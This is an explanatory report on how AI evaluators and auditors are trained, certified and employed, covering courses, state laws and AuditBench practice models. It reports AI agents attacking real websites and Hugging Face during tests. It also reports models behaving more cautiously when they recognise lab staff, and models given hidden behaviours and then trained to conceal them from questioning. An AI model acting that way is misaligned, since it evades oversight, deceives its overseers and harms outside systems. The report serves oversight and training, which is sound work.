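# Training and secondments for AI evaluation and oversight staff

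## What AI evaluators and auditors do, and why their skills differ

AI evaluation and oversight staff test advanced AI models and check the companies that build them. Most of their work concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Model evaluators work mostly on the software, designing and running tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user could get out of it. AI auditors mostly examine the company, using evidence to check whether its claims, controls and conduct meet stated criteria.

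The field was small and obscure until 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) attacked business and government websites that year during tests of their hacking ability, and the heads of leading AI companies then committed to having outsiders assess their models. Several American states wrote outside assessment into law, but nobody arranged for enough people to do the work. Good model evaluators are scarce, experienced auditors rarely know much machine learning, and very few people can do both jobs.

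Journalists and legislators often use "evaluator" and "auditor" interchangeably, and researchers do not always separate them either. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for safety risks, sorts audits into five categories, only one of which covers tests of the AI system itself. *Can AI be Auditable* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit more as an accountant would, as a systematic, independent examination of evidence, usually to see whether something complies with standards set beforehand.

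Auditors and model evaluators are worth training separately because their skills barely overlap. Auditors have less machine-learning skill than evaluators, which limits what they can check themselves. An auditor who cannot rerun a test or read its logs has to take someone else's word for the result, and that person often works for the developer.

### What a model evaluator has to know

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability in a test, through prompts, tools or further training. It matters because a model can fail a task that it is able to do. It may refuse, run out of the steps that the tester allowed, format a command wrongly, or wait for a reply from a tool that has crashed. In a table of results, each of these failures looks like a lack of ability. To distinguish them from a real lack of ability, the evaluator has to read the transcripts, repair the set-up and try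 again, sometimes for weeks. In tests for dangerous abilities, evaluators have an incentive to do less of this work, because a less thorough test makes the model look safer.

Experiment design means changing one thing at a time and knowing what the change would show. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development* (Krywko, September 2026) describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that kept the tasks the same and varied only who the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but when the supposed user worked at an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do so visibly, which makes the effect harder to catch, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that the field does not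 really know how to solve this. An evaluator unaware of this problem may record unusually careful behaviour and report it as typical of the model.

Evaluators also need statistics. Model outputs vary from run to run, so one result means little, and evaluators have to know how many runs it takes to support a claim and when those runs are not independent. For example, twenty variations on a theme that one person wrote in an afternoon provide less information than twenty independent tasks.

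Agent tooling is the most recent of these skills and the closest to plain software engineering. To test an agent, someone must build the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, as well as a sandbox, a sealed environment that keeps the agent from doing harm outside it. The sandbox must be secure because the agents that broke into real systems in the 2026 incidents did so during tests.

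Evaluators also use AI agents to read evidence, and they need the skill to catch the agents' mistakes. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how three outside researchers investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had six days on site and far more material than three people could read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Someone without technical experience probably wouldn't have noticed these problems.

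No single person covers all the subject matter. Policy guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and colleagues, as summarised by Jefferson Public Radio, call for experts in fields from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health and physical safety. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that the assessing team should mirror the development team role for role, because a team can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Taken literally, this stricter standard would require a small copy of the developer, which no outside body has. But it explains why generalist training alone won't close the gap in expertise.

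### What an AI auditor has to know

Auditors start from criteria. They can audit the claim that a developer tests every model for hacking ability before its staff may use it, but not the claim that "the model is safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, holds that an auditor needs a clear remit and a standardised test, and points out that some risks, including algorithmic bias, lack standard tests. Even with a test, somebody must decide what counts as passing. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* raises the question of whether a system passes at 50%, 80% or 81% of expectations. An auditor should be able to spot a missing or movable criterion before the work begins.

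A log that the auditor extracts from the developer's system herself is stronger evidence than a spreadsheet the developer prepared for her, and either is stronger than an assurance in a meeting. Much of the relevant evidence has nothing to do with the model's test scores. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. An auditor would ordinarily ask whether the monitoring software covers every place where staff use the model, and what the company did the last time the monitor raised an alarm. A skilled machine-learning researcher may never think to ask these questions.

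Auditors can't read everything, so they sample. If a monitor has raised 4,000 alarms, the auditor picks some and follows each one through to its outcome. The difficult part is making sure the list of alarms is complete, because even a perfect random sample from an incomplete list proves very little, as auditors of company accounts learn early.

Interviewing matters more than outsiders tend to expect. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving her none, and that she mainly needs access to people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made much the same point to NPR in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that employees tell you what you are missing. The skill lies in asking two people the same question separately, and asking each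 of them which record would support the answer.

Much of an auditor's independence depends on skill. Auditors have to know which ties disqualify them, which ties they may keep if they disclose them, and how to recognise mild pressure. Some rules are simple enough to teach in an hour. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes recusing anyone who holds shares in the company under assessment, or whose immediate family does, and barring assessors from selling repair work to the companies they assess. Auditors need longer to learn to recognise when they have begun to see things the company's way. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing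 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them.

Finally, the auditor has to write a report that a stranger can rely on. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee of an earlier version of the state's auditor bill gives a fair idea of the contents: the scope and objectives, the results and supporting documents, and steps the company could take to meet accepted standards. Kalkar and colleagues add that a report should set out what the assessors could not judge because information was missing, and that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding records.

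### Who employs them

Developers employ the people who know their models best. Their internal teams run most tests, and some also run audits. Verma and colleagues say these internal audits help improve products and check compliance. Outsiders put little trust in them, partly because companies conduct them differently and rarely publish the results.

Governments also employ evaluators and auditors. In the United States, one draft bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, license assessors. A British government institute tests models itself, and the European Union's AI Act sets staffing requirements for regulators.

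The third parties are mostly small. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test models, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, designs standards for audits. Large consultancies have also begun to enter the field. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

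The case for outside auditors rests on confidentiality as well as trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing more information cannot settle whether a developer's safeguards exist, because many of the details should stay confidential and take expert judgment to interpret. Other industries let independent auditors see the private material and publish only their conclusions. This requires auditors with expert judgment, and the technical gap shows how often they lack it.

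### One result, two readings

Evaluators and auditors look at the same claim differently. Suppose a developer gives its model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a practice network in five stages, and reports that the model succeeded in 0 of 10 runs.

Write p for the true chance of success in a single run. If the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. The larger p is, the more surprising ten failures would be. To find the largest p that the result leaves reasonably open, set that chance equal to 5% and solve:

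(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is about one in four. A model that succeeds once in twenty attempts on average would still fail all ten about 60% of the time, and an attacker who ran it twenty times would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

To bring the bound under 5%, the developer needs n failures in a row such that 0.95^n ≤ 0.05. That gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so 59 runs. A bound under 1% takes 299 runs. Financial auditors use the same calculation when they sample records. If they find no faulty records in a sample of 59, they may conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the records are faulty.

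A model evaluator who reads the ten transcripts finds that the model refused at the first step in four runs and was still making progress in three others when it reached the limit of twenty steps. Only the remaining three runs came to a natural end. If those three are the only real tests of ability, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. More runs of the same kind would not help, because fifty-nine refusals would show only that the model refuses. The 26% bound applied to this model with this prompt, these tools and this step limit, so it does not cover someone with a better set-up. The evaluator concludes that the elicitation was weak, and she would ask for new tests with a higher step limit and a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

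An AI auditor instead starts by asking for the server's own list of runs, and she counts twelve. The developer discarded two as "infrastructure errors", and the model had broken in during both. Discarding runs can be honest, since tools do crash, so she asks whether the rule for discarding them existed before the tests began and whether staff applied it to failures as well as successes. If the two runs count, the result is 2 of 12, with an upper bound of about 44%.

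She then compares versions of the test plan. The version from before the tests counted a run as a success if the model finished four of the five stages. The version from the week after the tests required all five. The model finished four stages in three of the ten reported runs, so under the original threshold it succeeded in five runs out of twelve.

Those three runs are the ones that hit the step limit. An auditor working alone might well accept the developer's explanation that the model "stalled" before the last stage, and an evaluator working alone would have analysed ten transcripts carefully without asking whether there were twelve. Kalkar and colleagues propose that, before testing starts, assessors record the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need, and that they document and justify any later change. This rule would have helped both the auditor and the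 evaluator, but it only works if somebody on the team can tell a harmless technical change from a convenient one.

### What the law asks of assessors

Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Transformer newsletter, 13 November), traces attempts to require outside assessment back to California's SB 1047, which failed in 2024. The first draft of New York's RAISE Act also required a third-party audit, but the version the governor signed did not. Illinois was the first state to pass such a requirement.

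Much of the newer legislation uses the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a body outside the developer that is licensed or designated to assess AI systems against set criteria. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American measures, except for the Massachusetts entry, which comes from Irwin.

| Measure | Status in autumn 2026 | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | A yearly independent audit of each large frontier developer, by auditors who are "competent" and financially independent of the companies |
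| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Would-be IVOs show a state agency their expertise, independence and documented methods; no developer has to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | AI auditors join a state register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | A pilot in which the state picks up to five expert-led IVOs; developers take part by choice |
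| Massachusetts, Mass Wins Act | In conference in the legislature | A yearly compliance audit, plus an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced in July 2026 | An assessment of the largest developers every six months, by IVOs with a licence through the Department of Commerce |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Twice-yearly audits by IVOs with a licence from CAISI |

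Irwin thinks the FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass in the current Congress, though safety advocates and AI firms have both praised its audit provisions. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are preparing another bill that includes IVOs. It would have the government do some of the assessments until there are enough IVOs.

These measures call for people with quite different skills. Illinois checks companies against their own promises, which is conventional auditing, and a good compliance specialist with some technical help could do it reasonably well. The FRONTIER Act would have assessors judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough, which requires understanding the models. Massachusetts would need auditors for the yearly compliance check and model evaluators for the risk evaluations in between.

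The laws leave "competent" and "expertise" for a court or an agency to define later, and the Illinois statute, as Kalkar and colleagues summarise it, doesn't even name an authority to do so. They also observe that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. California may be the first to create them. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both of its new laws, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), and in November his administration published recommendations that go much further. The state would license IVOs and, CalMatters reports, could revoke the licence of one that lacked technical expertise or independence. Large developers would face mandatory standards, and the IVOs would turn those standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings. UA.News' *California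 proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations aren't binding until the legislature acts.

In late September 2026 President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. The "or" is a problem because a company could satisfy the accord with a model evaluator who never looks at its conduct, or with an auditor who cannot check its tests. CNBC also found no settled answer on who would pay these outsiders, what they would see or whom they would report to.

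The accord, voluntary or not, has created work for outside evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the company presents these agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. Kalkar and colleagues worry that this kind of self-regulation will devalue outside assessment, because the company still chooses and pays its own assessor.

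### How many people there are

Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills to staff IVOs for a regime as strong as the Massachusetts one, and that training more may take longer than many realise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told her that very few people are both asking these technical and governance questions and able to answer them. Nat Purser of AVERI called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one. In September, Krywko heard the same complaint about a shortage of qualified people.

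This evidence is testimony, and some of the people giving it have a stake in the matter. Frazier teaches some of the skills that IVO work requires, and AVERI raises money to build the field. Still, I know of no one in the debate who claims the opposite, and the legislators drafting a transition period seem to believe the testimony.

No census of frontier AI evaluators or auditors seems to exist. The only headcount of a related field is *Who Audits the Auditors* (2023), which catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations that carried out algorithmic audits or did directly relevant work. It covered all algorithmic auditing, so most of those people may never have tested a frontier model, and the count is several years old.

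Existing teams give a rough idea of the staff and money this work requires. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that AVERI was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year including all costs. According to thezvi, Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI occupies six people for four months and examines only whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether safeguards would catch them. If each Massachusetts risk evaluation needed the same team for the same time, six specialists would work all year on one developer, with nobody yet assigned to biological weapons, cyberattacks or the compliance audit. This estimate is crude, but it suggests why people in the field are nervous.

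Drawing on earlier studies, Kalkar and colleagues also argue that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the contractors they hire. Evaluators and developers' employees often move in the same professional and social circles and share schools of thought about AI risk, which raises the fear that they will all overlook the same things.

I find it hard to see how the field could have started any other way, because the best place to learn how frontier models work is inside a company that builds them.

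 The experience that makes an assessor competent also compromises her, and every method of training has to strike some bargain between the two.

Recruiting experienced auditors also has limits, because the accountancy profession may not have many people to spare. ICAEW's *Is the world really running out of auditors* reports that the number of financial auditors is falling in many European countries, and that in some of them retirements outnumber new trainees.

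### Ways to train them

A course teaches set material to a group away from the job, usually with exercises and sometimes an examination. In supervised work, the trainee does real assignments while an experienced colleague checks them and is responsible for the result.

A secondment is a fixed-term loan of an employee to another organisation, after which the employer expects the person back. A regulator gains knowledge whether it sends staff to a developer or borrows an engineer from one, but the borrowed engineer may soon return to the company she helped to oversee.

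An outside assessor who works inside an AI developer is usually called an embedded evaluator. She has nearly the same access as an employee, but she works for another body and is there to assess. Resident inspectors have a similar, older role in banking and nuclear power. They work for a regulator and spend years at a firm or site it supervises.

Staff who stay in one post or site for a long time risk capture, which means drifting towards the interests or views of those they oversee. A common remedy is rotation, which moves staff between posts or sites on a schedule and also spreads knowledge. When people change jobs, a cooling-off period may bar them for a fixed time from working for, or from assessing, a former employer or client.

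A peer visit is a short stay at a similar institution to observe or take part in its work. Neither side oversees the other, so the risk of capture is low, but auditors who visit another audit office may not meet anyone who can test a model.

Certification formally confirms that a person has met a set standard of competence. Accreditation confirms that an organisation is competent to certify, test or audit. A certificate is only as reliable as the examination behind it, and the most direct examination is a proficiency test, in which the candidate works on a case whose right answer the examiner already knows. A reasonable test would give the candidate a developer's report of 0 successes in 10 runs, with evidence hidden in the files that two runs were discarded and the threshold was rewritten.

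## A university course in AI evaluation, and practice on models with planted faults

The closest thing to a degree in AI evaluation is the International Programme on AI Evaluation, which first ran from February to May 2026. ValgrAI's *The world’s first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation* lists 90 hours of online work, 20 hours of hands-on courses and a 40-hour final week in Valencia, for 40 students. ValgrAI, a graduate school and research network in the Valencia region, awards an "Expert Diploma" worth 15 European credits, a quarter of a full-time academic year. Universities usually count 25 to 30 hours of work per credit, so the diploma should take 375 to 450 hours, more than half of them outside the timetable.

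The syllabus has ten modules. It starts with an introduction to evaluation and the architecture of language models, then moves to metrics and experimental method, benchmarks, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find out how it fails). A module on construct-based evaluation uses ideas from psychology to examine what underlying ability a test is supposed to measure. The remaining modules cover interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), alignment and control, regulation, and the effects of AI on society. Each module includes a small project, and for the final project small teams design and run their own evaluation.

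The organisers wanted graduate students and people who may one day make decisions about AI, including technical researchers on safety teams. More than 600 people applied for the 40 places, according to *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026). Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for full scholarships for all 40 students.

The teachers come from universities such as Cambridge, Stanford and Princeton, and from the EU's AI Office, the UK's AI institute, Apollo Research, Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research, so students learn from regulators, outside evaluators and developers. UPV, the technical university in Valencia, calls its professor José Hernández-Orallo the driving force behind the programme. He also sits on the scientific committee that advises the AI Office. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*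 (2026) announced course seminars open to people outside the cohort, beginning with Tom Dietterich on estimating uncertainty and Joel Leibo on evaluating multi-agent systems. An audit office could use these seminars to try the material on its staff at no cost.

Nobody seems to have published what the first cohort went on to do. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter to which Hernández-Orallo contributes, reported that a cohort of "30+" had reached the final week, so some of the 40 may have dropped out. Mason-Williams was a doctoral student when he joined the course and still was when he wrote about it in September. He valued the course for teaching him to ask whether an evaluation method measures what it claims to measure, which is a good question for any assessor. The research he presented in Valencia came from a project with Microsoft Research. Such a project is normal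 for a doctoral student, but an auditor would have to disclose it before assessing Microsoft.

ValgrAI invites people to "join the next cohort" without giving dates, and it hopes to build the field's first master's degree on the course. Even if the course ran every year, it would train far fewer people than are needed. Forty graduates, all of them beginners, would staff six teams the size of the one Apollo Research has at OpenAI.

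### Bootcamps and research mentors

ARENA is a bootcamp in London that teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety work. Its eighth round ran full time for five weeks, from 25 May to 26 June 2026, with an optional first week on the basics. Applicants had to pass an interview and a coding test, which would exclude an experienced auditor who can't program in Python. Of 571 applicants, 26 finished the course, and 12 of those already had a doctorate or were working on one.

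Only one of the five weeks deals with evaluation. Participants work out who could do what harm with a model, write test questions, build agents, and learn Inspect, the UK institute's software for running tests. Their average rating of their own competence in evaluations rose from 3.7 out of 10 before the course to 7.3 afterwards, the highest final score of any technical week. They estimated that learning the material alone would have taken 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for the material on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it). Only one of the 26 participants named evaluations as the best part of the course.

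Their complaints partly explain this. Some said the exercises gave them little immediate feedback on whether their work was on track, and some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including baselines and statistical significance. An evaluator needs these skills to recognize how little "0 of 10 runs" proves. ARENA's participants, most of them strong programmers and scientists, could learn the software quickly, but they seem to have found it harder to learn how to judge the quality of an evaluation.

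By the end of the course, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before it started. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about through their time at ARENA, and eight more were applying. So the clearest effect this round had on careers by its last day was two hiring processes that could lead to jobs.

MATS places junior researchers with experienced ones, and its summer round had 98 scholars working with 57 mentors on alignment, governance and security (MATS, 2025). Every scholar had to present a project at a poster session. This resembles supervised work on the job, and it's probably the best of these formats for learning judgment, because the mentor sees the trainee's mistakes as they happen. But mentors are scarce, and with fewer than two scholars per mentor, the method can only grow as fast as the supply of mentors.

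Neither the Valencia syllabus nor ARENA's covers taking evidence from a company's own systems, interviewing its employees, or protecting an assessor's independence. Valencia's module on regulation comes closest. A MATS scholar would learn to interview only if the project required it. For now, these programmes train model evaluators. An accountant who wants to become an AI auditor could learn half of what she needs from the Valencia course, but would already have to know the rest.

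Coefficient Giving also funds both ARENA and the Valencia course, and Apollo Research supplies speakers to both. ARENA selects people partly for how likely they are to go into AI safety rather than general AI development. This makes sense for a charity that wants its money to go to safety work, but it also strengthens Kalkar and colleagues' concern about shared blind spots.

### Practice on planted faults

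A trainer can give students the feedback that ARENA's participants missed if she plants the fault herself. She changes a model so that it misbehaves in a known way, gives it to a trainee, and asks what is wrong with it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models and released them with the training data. They began with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and had it play "PRISM-4", an assistant from an invented company. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, appear only in particular situations.

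They planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones so that it would act normally most of the time. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 behaved this way. They took the idea for the documents from a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who also devised some of the investigation techniques that AuditBench tests.

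At this stage many of the models confessed when asked, which would have made the exercise too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore wrote a program that tricked the models into confessing, had another model rewrite the confessions so that they no longer revealed the behaviours, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. They also trained half of the models on the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and these models became the hardest to question. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

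The investigator in the experiments was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model.

Most extra tools helped less than one might expect. One technique drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text, because a model trained to hide something as an assistant may reveal it elsewhere. The agent did no better with this technique than with chat alone. When a second model wrote a large and varied set of texts to continue, the agent's success rate rose to 58.0%, the best overall result. But the gain depended heavily on how the models had been trained. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned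 the fault from documents and had the milder training against confession. Most of the advantage disappeared on models that had learned the fault from conversations and had the harsher training.

Tools that read or alter a model's internal workings had mixed results. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with milder hiding, but made almost no difference on the matching conversation-trained models. One tool, which pushes the model's internal state towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. Outside assessors often ask developers for this kind of deep access, with good reason. But without staff who know when to distrust a tool, they may do worse with that access than they would by patiently talking to the model.

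Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why a good tool can fail to help an agent. The agent may barely use it, may not be able to tell signal from noise in the output, or may see the right evidence but never form the right hypothesis. A human beginner could easily fail in the same ways. A trainer could address each problem separately, for example by giving trainees tool output that contains the decisive evidence and asking only for hypotheses.

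The exercise is well suited to training investigators because the answer is known, the difficulty is adjustable, and a smaller set of models, built on Qwen 3 14B, needs less computing power. It could also teach trainees to switch tools rather than rely on one. When the agent could read transcripts from Petri, an automated tester, it identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60.

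But the exercise has a serious flaw because the trainee knows there is something to find. Real assessors must also be able to conclude that nothing is wrong. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) comes closer to real assessment. It gave an automated auditor answers from 14 AuditBench models, from "student" models trained to imitate them, and from clean models. The auditor had no list of possible faults and could answer that there was none. It sometimes reported faults that did not exist, usually a vague, harmless-sounding goal that one could attribute to almost any model. Even when it was right about the behaviour, it sometimes missed the mechanism.

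How often a report of a fault is right depends on how many of the models are faulty. Suppose an investigator detects 58% of faulty models and wrongly reports a fault in 20% of clean ones. If 50 of 100 models are faulty, she makes 29 correct reports and 10 false ones, so about 74% of her reports are right. If only 5 are faulty, she makes about 3 correct reports and 19 false ones, so about 13% are right. She would not learn this by practising on a set in which every model is faulty. A better exercise would use mostly clean models, allow one guess instead of ten, and deduct marks for a false report.

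AuditBench also doesn't test people. It is not known whether someone who has practised on ten of these models would do better on the eleventh, or whether the skill would carry over to a frontier model whose fault nobody planted. Because the behaviours are public, a trainer who wanted to examine people rather than let them practise would need to create new faults.

The models also come without a company around them, so trainees have no employees to interview, no incomplete logs, and no test plan that somebody rewrote afterwards. A trainer could add these. She could write a folder of invented records for PRISM-4, with a few contradictions in it, and give the folder and the model to an auditor and an evaluator working as a pair. The two would have to explain their evidence to each other. Preparing the exercise would take her a few weeks at most.

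### Whether training changes work

Research on workplace training usually measures whether people liked the training, whether they learned anything, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets better results. *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) pooled the published studies on each of these outcomes.

| What the studies measured | Average effect size (d) | Results pooled | People |
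|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 0.60 | 15 | 936 |
| Learning | 0.63 | 234 | 15,014 |
| Behaviour at work | 0.62 | 122 | 15,627 |
| Organisational results | 0.62 | 26 | 1,748 |

The effect size d is the difference between the trained and untrained averages, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.62 means the average trained person scores higher than about 73% of untrained people. Arthur and colleagues call an effect of this size medium to large.

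The table shows almost the same average effects on learning and on behaviour, but this doesn't establish that people take everything they learn back to work. The averages pool different numbers of results, and companies may be more likely to measure behaviour where the new skill is easy to see. Grossman (2011), reviewing research on how training transfers to work, cites another result from the same meta-analysis, in which the effects shrank substantially when researchers compared learning with later behaviour on the job. That comparison is more direct evidence, and it suggests that a good part of what people learn in training doesn't carry over to their work.

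It is harder to say how much gets lost. Grossman repeats a 1982 estimate that only 10% of spending on training carries over to the job, but this measures money rather than skill and is a weak basis for planning. Grossman also cites a 2008 meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.22 between knowledge transfer in organisations and their performance. Squaring it gives about 5%, the share of the variation in performance associated with variation in knowledge transfer. Because this figure is about organisations, it is little guide to what one trainee remembers.

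*Effectiveness of training in organizations* also reports that the effect varied with the training method and the skill. Later meta-analyses often cover a single kind of training. *Leadership Training Design, Delivery, and Implementation* (Lacerenza, 2017), for example, covers leadership training and lists earlier work on managers going back to studies from 1914. Reading an agent's transcripts is very different from anything in that literature, so the general averages are best treated as a rough guess for AI evaluators until somebody measures how well their training works.

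By these standards, the AI courses have mostly measured reactions. ARENA's self-ratings from before and after the course are a little better, since they cover particular tasks such as designing an evaluation, but people who have just spent five weeks on a subject tend to feel more competent whether or not they are. When ARENA asked participants how accurate their first ratings had been, most stood by them, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, so for them, at least, part of the measured gain comes from correcting a low first rating.

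A proper test would be cheap. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.62 at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.62² ≈ 41 people in each group.

The Valencia course has 40 places and had over 600 applicants. The organisers could pick the best 80 or so and admit half of them by lottery. A few months after the course, they could test all of them on the same unfamiliar models, some faulty and some clean. If the trained half did clearly better, the field would have its first real evidence that a course produces better evaluators. The applicants who lost the lottery would need a reason to come back for the test, and paying them would probably be enough.

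### What AI tools leave for people to learn

All of this assumes that a person does the investigating, but AI agents increasingly do part of it, so trainers have to decide what is still worth teaching.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues had 71 students at an American university look for failures in an AI shopping assistant. Most had never attacked a model before. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI helpers, in varying order. The first helper suggested attacks, the second read the finished conversation and flagged possible failures, and the third drafted the report.

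The students' average attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. They also tried more strategies, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. The first helper clearly made up for some lack of experience among people with no ideas of their own. Thirty students improved and 6 got worse, but 35, almost half, found nothing with or without help.

The students may also have learned something from the suggestions. Attacks that they wrote themselves while a helper was available succeeded 12.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% in the unaided round. Park and colleagues avoid calling this a learning effect. About half of the students used the helpers first, so their later unaided round could show whether any improvement lasted. But six students complained that the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, and one noticed that he had begun to copy their style.

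The other two helpers did more of the students' work for them. Where the second helper flagged a failure, students entered the same category 96% of the time and the same severity 81% of the time. When a drafting helper was available, students submitted 150 of 160 reports without a single edit. The reports had a median length of 52 words, against 16 for those that students wrote alone, so a supervisor might well have thought them more thorough. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

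The success rates need some caution. Students decided whether an attack had succeeded after reading the AI's opinion, and no independent expert checked their judgments. Some of the rise from 4.0% to 14.2% may therefore reflect students agreeing with the AI. They didn't always agree with it, since the helper flagged 275 of 310 attempts as model failures and the students counted only 51 as successful attacks. They seem to have copied its labels more readily than its verdict on whether an attack succeeded. A twelve-minute classroom exercise is also a poor model of a professional audit, in which someone has to sign the report.

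Still, the pattern suggests that a course can spend less time on producing attack ideas and first drafts, which AI tools already do fairly well, and more on checking finished judgments that sound right. People don't seem to learn this skill by being handed finished judgments. A trainer could have students write down their own verdict before they see the AI's, or plant mistakes in the AI's drafts, as one plants faults in a model, and count how many the students catch.

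Somebody also has to test the evaluation tools. Park and colleagues interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce, and one of them said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." The interviewees wanted to know when the attack strategies were last updated, what the tools had left untested, and whether they could replay a successful attack after a repair. These are audit questions about coverage and records. If the number of failures falls from month to month, the product may have improved, or somebody may have changed the tool that detects failures. Nobody can tell which without a dated record of both versions.

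## Certificates and proficiency tests for AI auditors

People who hire AI auditors usually can't judge their skill directly, so a certificate is the best substitute. Several professional bodies already award one. Their exams cover management, law and audit method, and all are multiple choice, so no candidate has to test a model.

### What the existing certificates test

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. PECB, which certifies professionals, offers a five-day course for people who want to audit these systems. The first four days cover the standard and the stages of an audit, and candidates take the exam on the fifth. The exam is open-book, according to *PECB Certified ISO/IEC 42001 Auditor*, a page from Digicomp, a Swiss company that sells the course.

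The title PECB awards depends on experience as well as the exam. Someone who has passed but has no audit experience is a "provisional auditor". A lead auditor needs five years of work, two of them in AI management, and 300 hours of audit activities. A senior lead auditor needs ten years of work, seven of them in AI management, and 1,000 hours. A candidate in 2026 would therefore need to have started in AI management by 2019, four years before the standard was published. An employer who sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a CV should ask which grade the candidate holds, and also who issued the certificate, because BSI, the British standards body, runs its own lead auditor course.

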